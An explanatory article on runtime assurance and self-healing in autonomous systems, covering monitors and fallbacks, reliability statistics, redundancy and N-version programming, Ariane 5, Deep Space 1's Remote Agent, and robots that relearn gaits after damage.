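# Runtime assurance, introspection and self-healing in autonomous systems

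## What runtime assurance adds to testing and verification

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and intervening to keep it within stated safety limits. Engineers use it in aircraft, drones, cars, robots and, more recently, software agents when they cannot establish before deployment that the system will always behave safely. A related idea is introspection, in which a system estimates its own faults or likely errors from its inputs, internal states or outputs. Another is self-healing, which restores acceptable function after a fault or an attack without human repair.

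One drone flight can illustrate most of the vocabulary. On June 19, 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a University of Texas team set a ten-pound drone to hover about 60 feet above the sand. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the team then broadcast counterfeit GPS signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away, and the drone's receiver locked on to them. The signals falsely indicated that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot, which was set to hold altitude, flew it downwards. According to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, only an operator standing by to take manual control kept it from hitting the ground.

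*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives definitions that fit this flight closely. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service. At White Sands the counterfeit signal was the fault, the false climb rate inside the navigation software was the error, and the descent was the failure. A malicious fault from outside is an attack, and it usually needs a weakness inside the system to exploit, which here was the lack of authentication in civil GPS signals. While the attack lasted, the drone was compromised, meaning that an attacker controlled some of its inputs, memory, software or decisions.

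Many errors never become failures, because the system may overwrite the wrong value before using it. Runtime assurance uses the interval between an error and a failure to intervene. A monitor is a component that observes the running system and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention. A fallback is the simpler controller or action that then takes over, and recovery is the return to acceptable service. At White Sands, a person served as both monitor and fallback. Shepard and colleagues wanted to automate both roles, and recommended that heavier civil drones carry navigation systems that can resist or detect spoofing, with a GPS-free mode as the fallback.

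A fallback can depend on the part that has failed. Operators commonly program a drone to fly home if its radio link drops for, say, 30 seconds, which helps only if the drone can still navigate. Scientific American reports that in August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link, did not follow its return instructions, and wandered into the restricted airspace around Washington for half an hour before its operators regained control.

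"Fault injection" has two meanings, and the White Sands trial had something of both. In testing, engineers cause faults on purpose to find out whether a system's defences work, for example by flipping a bit in memory or cutting off a sensor and checking whether the alarm sounds. Avižienis and colleagues treat this as a way to measure coverage, the probability that a protective mechanism works given that the fault has occurred. In security, fault injection is an attack in which an intruder causes the fault, for instance through power fluctuations, radiation or heat. They give the example of a person warming memory chips with a hairdryer until the resulting errors permit a security violation. The physical event may be identical in both cases, but an attacker can look for faults that are missing from the tester's list of expected ones, so high coverage in a test campaign is weak evidence about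 coverage against an intruder.

### Three kinds of evidence

Engineers have three main ways to gain confidence in an autonomous system. They can test it on chosen inputs, prove mathematically that a model of it satisfies a specification, or monitor it in service and intervene when necessary.

| | Testing | Formal verification | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers examine | A finite sample of executions | A model of the system, or its code, across all behaviours the model allows | The one execution now under way |
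| What they can establish | The presence of faults, and a statistical bound on the failure rate | That a stated property holds throughout the model | Whether a property holds now and, with a sound fallback, that the system stays within its limits |
| What has to be true | The sample resembles real use, and someone can tell right results from wrong ones | The model matches the machine and its surroundings, and the specification captures what people wanted | The monitor can measure what matters, the fallback works, and enough time remains |
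| How it typically goes wrong | The dangerous case was not in the sample | The world departs from the model | The alarm comes too late or not at all |

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, present runtime assurance as a way to cover the gaps left by testing and verification. Tests and proofs are both done at design time, and neither can guarantee that the system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

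*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the mechanism as a filter. It takes the system's current state and the main controller's intended command, and outputs a command as close to the intended one as safety allows. The main controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, since the filter's guarantee does not depend on how that controller works. Engineers can therefore replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof. The filter is also generally easier to verify because it has no performance goals to meet. The paper warns, however, that the filter does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

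Runtime assurance still depends on an accurate model. A monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, so its designers need a model of what the fallback can do. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it violates no safety limit, but no braking system can stop it in the roughly 14 milliseconds before it reaches the wall. It is outside the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the true region is smaller than the calculated one and the guarantee no longer holds.

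Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties cannot be monitored because they concern future behaviour or physical quantities that no sensor measures, or because they take too long to compute. Engineers cannot directly check that "the car will never hit a wall", for example, so they have to check a present condition instead, such as "the distance ahead exceeds the stopping distance". This substitute is safe only if the model of braking is right.

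### How much testing would be enough

The case for adding runtime assurance rests partly on how low the required failure rates are. In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that none is expected in the operating life of all aircraft of a type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that this requires a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, because a modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each.

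Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate r would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

For r = 10⁻⁹, this comes to 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously and 342 years for a thousand units. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r.

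Other published figures differ because they rest on different criteria. Bloomfield and Rushby arrive at 115,000 years by using a weaker one: after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50–50. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that the expected time to the first failure of one unit was 1.14 million years, using a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ failure probability over a ten-hour mission. All these criteria support the conclusion Littlewood also reaches in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

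American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To show that a self-driving car has a rate of one per billion, a developer would need about 3 billion miles without a fatal accident, which a large fleet could drive. But Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will demand cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing that a car is 100 times safer would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident, all on the same version of the software.

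Developers can improve a program by fixing bugs during testing, but they still need a very long time to find the rare ones. Butler and Finelli estimated how long using an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The chance of failure per input fell quickly and fairly regularly, from 0.98 after the first removal to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need to reach about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

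The limit has an exception for programs that rarely receive input, because the testing needed depends on the number of inputs. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run it in a tenth of a second, it could reach the target in 16 days of testing. Flight control and driving software are at the other extreme, because they receive inputs almost continuously.

Airliners still fly, and have a good safety record, because testing is only the last part of the evidence. Their makers first write down what each critical part must do, then trace those requirements through specification and design to the code, and record the argument in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this work justifies 95% confidence that no dangerous fault remains, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. That is ten times what the same testing would support for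 a system about which nothing else is known. Regulators also don't need to ask for evidence covering the whole lifetime at once. If the first year of service amounts to 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, which ten units can complete in six weeks. Experience from the first year then provides evidence for the second.

### Why learned components make it worse

A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data, which undermines that strategy. Nobody wrote a requirement for each of its millions or billions of weights, so an auditor cannot trace line by line how the component does what it should do. Its developers know that it worked on the training examples and hope that it will work on similar ones. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that conventional assurance requires near-complete understanding of critical parts, which they consider infeasible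 for learned components. A system that contains them may therefore not qualify for the tenfold gain, in which case its assurance rests on the same statistics as that of a system whose internals are unknown.

Zheng and colleagues cite tools that can prove properties of neural networks of the size used in control and perception, and a learned emergency-braking controller that has been verified. These proofs hold for a specified set of inputs and a specified model of the vehicle. It's hard to write a specification for a component that interprets camera images, because no one has a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian".

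The inputs also change after deployment. The 3/r calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but a learned component's rate depends heavily on how closely its current inputs resemble the training data. New road layouts or a different population of patients can raise the rate even if the software stays the same. Developers also update the software often. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles around the clock and replaces the model every month. Each version accumulates 730,000 hours, and if it has no failures in that time, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That limit is about 4,000 times higher than the aviation figure, and the count starts again the next month unless the company can argue that the new version is no worse than the old.

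*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) concludes that a safety argument fixed at design time may become outdated once the system is in service. A monitor with its own fallback is attractive here because any guarantee it has still holds when the learned component is updated.

### The recovery sequence and its time budget

An alarm protects people only if it leads to a response. The full process has five steps: the system detects an error, diagnoses which part caused it, contains the damage, restores acceptable function, and adapts so that the same fault does less harm in future. To restore function, the system can switch to a spare part or a simpler controller, or return to a state it saved earlier, which is called rollback. A system can rarely recover fully from an event its designers did not expect, so Bagchi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital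 Guardians*, ask only for "just good enough" recovery that keeps the safety-critical functions running.

The steps must together take less time than the harm takes to arrive:

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(contain) + t(restore) + t(adapt) < t(harm).

The steps do not always have to follow the formula's order. A quick containment step, such as stopping the vehicle, can postpone the harm and leave time for diagnosis, and adaptation can often wait until the system is safe. The safety pilot at White Sands knew in advance that an attack was coming and so needed no time for diagnosis, an advantage that a real victim would lack.

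An F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 had much less time to recover. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, called three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, an automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. At the dive's average rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. The system did not diagnose the cause of the dive, because the correct response to an imminent crash was the same whether the pilot was unconscious or distracted.

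In the Uber crash of March 2018, also in Arizona, the self-driving car's software used up the available time on perception. Bloomfield and Rushby list how it classified a woman walking a bicycle across the road. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds it repeatedly reclassified her, as "other", a vehicle again, a bicycle, unknown and then a bicycle again. The tracking software never established a path for her, and the car hit and killed her. Five seconds would have been ample time to brake if the software had settled early on any classification that called for braking.

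A monitor that reacts to every odd reading will raise false alarms, but one that averages readings to suppress noise responds more slowly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat monitor that triggers when the average of the last five temperature readings rises above 21 degrees. If the temperature jumps from 19.5 to 22 degrees, the monitor triggers only when four of the five readings come from after the jump. This delay is harmless for a heater, but steering and braking run on cycles of a few milliseconds, which is why Bagchi and colleagues insist that this layer of control stay on board the vehicle and not depend on a wireless link.

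### Assurance for the monitor

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor is sound. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who come from the field of aircraft and nuclear plant certification, argue that this assumption needs proof like any other. Checking a system and correcting it both add complexity and can introduce new failures and hazards. A sprinkler system, for example, reduces the danger from fire, but the sprinklers can fail. A monitor can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and a false alarm is itself dangerous if it makes a car stop suddenly on a motorway.

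Copilot, the NASA software behind the thermostat example, shows that the worry is practical. It lets engineers describe a monitor in a high-level language, then generates the C code that runs on the vehicle. Scott and colleagues built a checker that proves, for each monitor, that the generated code behaves as described. While developing it, they found that Copilot could produce code that had memory-safety bugs or computed the wrong result, including a function that returned 1 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 0. The maintainers have since fixed these bugs. The checker took just under a year to build, so this kind of assurance is feasible for a small monitor. However, it proves only that the code matches the description, not that the description captures the right safety property.

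Bloomfield and Rushby's more serious objection is that a monitor may lack reliable information about the world. They regard a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace as a good case for runtime assurance, because conventional navigation software can check its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. They consider a self-driving car a bad case because its monitor needs pedestrians' locations, which normally come from a learned perception component. If that component misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same data will approve the fatal manoeuvre.

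Designers can give the monitor its own simple sensing and have it brake when something is close ahead. They can then assure it by conventional means, but its interventions are crude and it covers only some accidents. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections. Alternatively, designers can give the monitor learned perception, which allows earlier and gentler responses, but the monitor then depends on the same kind of component that nobody could assure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering the two, as nuclear plants do, with a capable safety system that handles most problems and a simple, thoroughly assured one that rarely has to act. They caution against multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, since a scene that makes one layer fail may well make the other fail too.

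Hobbs and colleagues are more optimistic and see runtime assurance as a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers. Much of the difference is due to the applications. Their guarantees assume that the system's state is known, and a jet's altitude is far easier to measure than the positions of everyone on a city street. But even enforcing a minimum altitude requires reliable sensor data. A monitor that did so at White Sands using the drone's own navigation estimate would have relied on data the attacker had falsified, no matter how carefully its code had been verified.

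## Redundancy, onboard diagnosis and robots that relearn (1950s onwards)

Early computers contained thousands of valves and relays, which often failed. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that engineers could, in principle, build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by copying each part and taking a majority vote. Voting masks a fault by keeping the wrong value from reaching the output. The machine keeps running without a pause, and nobody has to identify the faulty copy.

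Suppose that three units do the same job, that each works with probability p, and that they fail independently. The vote is right if at least two of them work. All three work with probability p³, and exactly two work with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three may be the one that fails. The reliability of the trio is therefore

R = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.99, R is about 0.9997, so the chance of failure falls from 1% for one unit to about 0.03% for three.

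Voting only helps if each unit is more likely to work than to fail. The gain over a single unit is R − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On a long mission where each unit fails at a constant rate and nobody repairs it, p drops below one half after about 0.69 of a unit's average lifetime, and from then on the trio is less reliable than a single unit. The trio's average lifetime is only five sixths of a single unit's. Triple redundancy therefore suits short flights, or systems in which someone replaces failed units.

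The formula also assumes that the parts fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail for the same reason, such as a flood, a bad power supply or a design mistake present in every copy. Adding a 0.1% chance of such an event to the example raises the trio's total chance of failure from 0.03% to about 0.13%, and the shared cause accounts for more than three quarters of that total. Using units a tenth as likely to fail on their own would cut the independent part to 0.0003%, but the total would stay just above 0.1%.

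### Programs that fail together

The problem is acute in software, because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. By the mid-1980s Airbus was running two different programs for the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was doing the same for signals around Gothenburg. Both systems used the two programs to detect faults rather than outvote them. If the programs disagreed, the Airbus system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures, while the railway's signals turned red.

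Some advocates even argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would make up the difference. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. These arguments assumed that different programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of that assumption.

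They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program was a simplified anti-missile system that took in radar reflections, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a twenty-eighth program, which had already been through several million tests.

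Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the programs had failed independently, as the theory assumed, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 coincident failures, a tenth of the number observed.

The published counts also allow an estimate of how much voting would have helped. An average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and two or more programs in a randomly chosen trio would have failed together on about 37. Voting could therefore still have cut failures roughly 19-fold, a worthwhile gain. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about one joint failure in a million cases, an improvement of more than 600-fold. Anyone who certified the trio using the formula that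 assumes independence would have overstated its reliability by a factor of more than 30.

The reason is that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers tended to make mistakes in the same places. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. These programmers hadn't copied from each other, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

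The experiment covered one application and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold everywhere. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. The dispute is hard to settle at the reliability levels that matter most. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that extremely reliable programs fail independently, because their failures are too rare to observe in any practical test.

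People are starting to experiment with N-version programming again now that language models have made programs cheap enough, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It notes that cost was always a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. If one model writes all the versions, though, its misconceptions are an obvious possible cause of shared failures.

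### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure attitude and motion. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran alongside it as a spare. On June 4, 1996, about 37 seconds into the flight, both shut down. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the events to a failed number conversion. The units ran a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4. One of its results depended on horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up much faster than Ariane 4. When the software tried to convert this result from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, the value exceeded the integer's maximum of 32,767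 and the processor raised an error.

The specification required a unit that detected any such error to report it, store the details and shut down its processor. The spare unit did so first. The active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

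The unprotected conversion was the fault, and the overflow was an error in a value that was no longer needed. The error became a failure because the processor responded by stopping. The Board blamed a culture that addressed only random hardware failures. Switching to an identical backup makes sense when a processor stops because of a damaged chip, but a design mistake will stop the backup too. The rocket then loses what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment", which could have gone on supplying their best estimate of its attitude.

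A ground test with simulated signals from the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the problem, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' specification. The full flight simulations used software models in place of the real units. The Board concluded that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct, and that backup arrangements must allow for software failures.

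### Diagnosis from a model

A spacecraft millions of miles from Earth cannot carry three of every component, so its software has to find out what has broken and work around it. The traditional method is a list of anticipated failures, each with a prepared response. *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (1996) argued that a spacecraft could face far too many failure scenarios over its life for engineers to list before launch. It introduced Livingstone, a program that works out both the fault and the repair from a general description of the spacecraft.

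Livingstone was one of three parts of the Remote Agent, an experimental program that ran NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for part of a week in May 1999. A planner turned goals from the ground, such as thrusting for a certain number of hours, into a schedule. An executive broke the schedule down into commands. Livingstone monitored those commands and the sensor readings to determine what state the hardware was in, and reported it to the executive.

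*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the method. The model lists the modes each component can be in, including broken ones, and how the component behaves in each mode. A combination of modes is a possible explanation only if it fits the commands sent and the sensor values received. If the executive switches on a device and the device's status sensor still reads "off", something must be broken, and either a stuck switch or a broken sensor would explain the reading. If another sensor shows the device drawing power, the switch can't be stuck, so the only remaining explanation is a broken status sensor. The method does not need a sensor on every part, because the model connects the parts that sensors can measure to those they can't.

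Livingstone used the same model to find a repair. The executive sent it the conditions the current plan needed, and Livingstone recommended an action that would restore them. If no action would, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new one from the planner.

The flight team simulated four failures, which looked real to the Remote Agent. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes the responses:

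| Simulated failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using |
| Electronics unit not responding | Reactivated the unit |
| Faulty sensor | Identified the sensor as the problem, not the device it measured |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

These were good demonstrations of the principle, but engineers had chosen the faults and rehearsed them on the ground. The most informative fault of the week was unplanned.

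### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Less than a day into the experiment, the Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped because two of its tasks were waiting for each other, a condition known as deadlock.

In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain how the deadlock happened. One task kept a count of the events it had handled. Before going to sleep, it compared its count with the current total, and if the two matched, it slept until the next event. If an event arrived after the comparison but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it. The other task would not produce another event until the sleeping one sent it a signal, so neither could continue.

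The bug appeared only with very unlucky timing. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered it, and JPL counted about 3,000 runs on Earth without it. The most realistic test equipment was scarce and ran only at real-time speed. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team could fit only ten tests into four weeks on one of those machines. More tests would not necessarily have helped, because testers could not control the order in which the tasks ran.

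A model checker is a program that can explore every possible ordering of steps in a simplified model of the software. In 1997 Havelund's group applied one, called SPIN, to part of the executive. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks, and each check then took at most 20 seconds. SPIN found five errors. One of them, a gap between checking for an event and going to sleep, had exactly the same form as the later deadlock. The group recommended closing the gap by making the two steps indivisible.

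Programmers made the same mistake in another part of the code, which they wrote after the 1997 check. When the group heard about the failure in flight, they gave themselves a weekend to find the cause without help from the flight team. Some of them recognised the pattern while reading the code, and by Sunday morning the model checker had confirmed the deadlock.

JPL credited the Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible reasons for the bug, but people on the ground made the diagnosis. Livingstone's model described switches, sensors and valves, not the executive's own tasks. The flight team wrote a patch but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur. They ran the remaining tests in a new six-hour session on the Friday and completed the experiment's objectives.

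### Computers that manage themselves

In 2001 IBM proposed a similar approach for ordinary computing. Companies' networks had become so complicated that even skilled administrators could barely keep them running. IBM called the approach autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. Administrators would set general policies, and the systems would configure, optimise, protect and heal themselves.

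The usual design is a loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. When a website becomes slow, for example, the monitoring step collects response times from each server, and analysis traces the delay to one failing machine. Planning selects a spare, and execution redirects the traffic to it. All four steps draw on shared knowledge about the system and its policies. Livingstone and its executive, which managed a spacecraft, had much the same structure.

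This loop is easier to run in a data centre, which has spare machines and a description of the network that stays correct after one of them breaks. A robot that loses a leg has no spare, and its model of its own body is no longer correct.

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson dealt with the second problem in 2006 by having a four-legged robot learn the model. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models of its body that could explain the readings. It then chose a next movement for which the candidates predicted different results, so that the outcome would rule some of them out. Once it had a good model, the robot used it to work out a gait. When the researchers shortened a leg, the robot revised the model and worked out a new gait.

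### A map of gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a damaged six-legged robot that looked for a gait that still worked without diagnosing the damage. Similarly, a dog with an injured paw can find a less painful way to limp without knowing which bone is broken.

The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait, so there were too many possible gaits to search easily. Trying them at random would take hours, and a standard search method run directly on the 36 numbers found no working gait. The researchers therefore prepared a map of gaits in simulation before the robot went into service, which they had to do only once for each robot design. They sorted gaits by the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground and divided each share into five levels, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types of gait. After simulating millions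 of gaits, the computer had stored the fastest it could find for about 13,000 of these types, along with the predicted speed.

After damage, the robot works through a loop:

1. It notices that it is walking more slowly than expected.
2. It selects a gait from the map, balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty about the prediction.
3. It walks with that gait for a few seconds and measures its actual speed with a depth camera.
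4. It corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar gaits.
5. It stops if the best speed measured so far exceeds 90% of the best speed now predicted anywhere on the map. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Step 4 is what makes the search fast. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar gaits have similar errors. After the first trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction is

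new prediction for B = old prediction for B + s × (measured speed of A − predicted speed of A),

where A is the gait just tested and s is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that relies on the middle left leg, and that this leg is missing. The robot tries the gait and manages 0.05. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 then loses 0.20 from its prediction, so one failed trial rules out a whole family of gaits. If the best remaining prediction is 0.22 and the robot reaches 0.21 on its next trial, it stops, because 0.21 is more than 90% of 0.22.

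The researchers tested the physical robot under six conditions, 40 times each. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three. The table gives median speeds, in metres per second, for the undamaged robot and the four kinds of damage.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
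| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With one leg shortened by half, the robot walked as fast as it had with the standard gait when intact. Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. A typical run fits the "less than two minutes" stated in the paper's abstract, but the slowest 5% took 134 seconds or more. The method also worked on a robotic arm with 14 different combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually in under 30 seconds.

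A minute is acceptable for a robot that can stand still and wait, but it would be far too long for an aircraft. Each trial is also risky, since a damaged robot may fall over while testing a bad gait. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) further objects that the Gaussian process requires heavy computation and that the method does not cope with changing, unknown terrain.

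### An underwater vehicle with prepared responses

A system can recover much faster if its designers have already worked out what to do about each fault. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (2021), Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues built such a system for a small underwater vehicle and tested it in simulation. The vehicle has six thrusters, two for vertical movement and four for moving and turning horizontally. If weed or a fishing net slows one of the horizontal thrusters, the vehicle pulls to one side.

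Once a second, a neural network receives the six thruster commands, the six actual rotation speeds and the commanded change of heading, and estimates which thruster is weak and by how much. A separate check, using a statistical method called conformal prediction, compares the reading with earlier examples and rejects estimates that look unreliable. The software then follows fixed rules. If a thruster still has 50% to 90% of its normal efficiency, the software reduces its partner's thrust to match, so that the vehicle runs straight again. Below 50%, it turns both off, and the vehicle continues slowly on the remaining pair.

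The researchers used 349 simulated runs to train and calibrate the network. They then simulated 60 missions with a weakened thruster, running each one with and without the system, for a total of more than 400 runs. The new missions had sharper turns than the training runs, and the network alone was right 84% of the time on them. The check rejected about one estimate in eight, and accuracy rose to 94%.

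The vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions without the system and 6 with it. In all 6, a rear thruster had dropped to 41%. The software took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond. Stojcsics and colleagues also report that the average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 metres to about 1.6, but this comparison overstates the improvement, because the first figure includes the failed missions and the second leaves out the two types of fault that still caused failures. Including them raises the second average to about 2.0 metres, which is still a large improvement.

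When the check rejects an estimate, the software treats the thrusters as healthy. This avoids needless reconfiguration, but the software would not respond to a real fault that produces unfamiliar readings. The results also come entirely from a simulator, and a single weak thruster is a much simpler problem than most damage at sea.

### Recent work on damaged robots

Recent experiments have made progress with real walking robots, although the 2014 study still has the most thorough physical trials. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies gaits and selects the best, to get a real robot walking with legs missing. In two of the scenarios the robot had fallen over before recovery, so there was no earlier gait to compare with. The search settled on a solution within 30 generations every time. The real robot drifted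 off its heading more than the simulation predicted, partly because of play in the legs and an unbalanced centre of mass.

Many researchers now train a single neural network to handle faults, which removes the need for a search after damage. They disable joints at random in simulation while the network learns to walk, so that it also learns to compensate. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes how this work has moved from a few listed faults to wider ranges of joint and severity, and then to failures absent from training. It also notes that nearly all of this work concerns walking. On a robot with an arm, a weak leg also affects the arm's reach and steadiness, which methods designed for walking do not address.

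Small robots can often compensate for a dead motor with quick, forceful steps, but a heavy one has less strength to spare. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained the controller of a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to change the rhythm of its steps when a motor loses power. During training, part of the system had access to information that a real robot lacks, and the controller learned to infer a summary of it from the robot's body sensors. The team did not give it a separate strategy for each faulty leg. They tested the physical robot only on flat ground; the tests on uneven ground were in simulation.

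A gait that works for a few seconds may not last. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) uses short trials after damage, but selects gaits using records of how each performs as the robot keeps walking. These records include whether the robot stays up, how much energy it uses and whether its movement deteriorates. The robot starts each trial from wherever the last one left it, as it would have to outside a laboratory. The quality of the final gait improved in all three classes of damage.

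### Adaptation and prior verification

The objection to all these methods is that the machine ends up running a different controller from the one engineers verified, so the earlier tests and proofs may no longer apply. On Deep Space 1, code written after the formal check reintroduced a kind of bug that the check had already found, and managers declined to upload even a small fix because it had not been tested enough. A controller that rewrites itself after damage makes such changes without review, at a time when the machine differs most from the one its engineers tested.

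Before the flight, Nayak and colleagues faced a similar worry from spacecraft operators, who were used to checking every command sequence in advance and saw a risk in software that could put together "new untested sequences" in an emergency. In response, the team tested many variations of the planned scenarios. They also ensured that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would disable the Remote Agent completely.

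That command is a simple case of runtime assurance, the general reply, in which the controller may change but the verified limit and fallback around it stay fixed. Engineers can also restrict which changes the controller can make. The underwater vehicle's network does not learn in service and can only choose among prepared thruster settings. Fixed rules with higher priority bring the vehicle to the surface if its battery runs low or a sensor fails. Cully's robot has more freedom, but it still selects from a finite map of gaits, which engineers could screen beforehand for any that strain the motors or tip the body too far.

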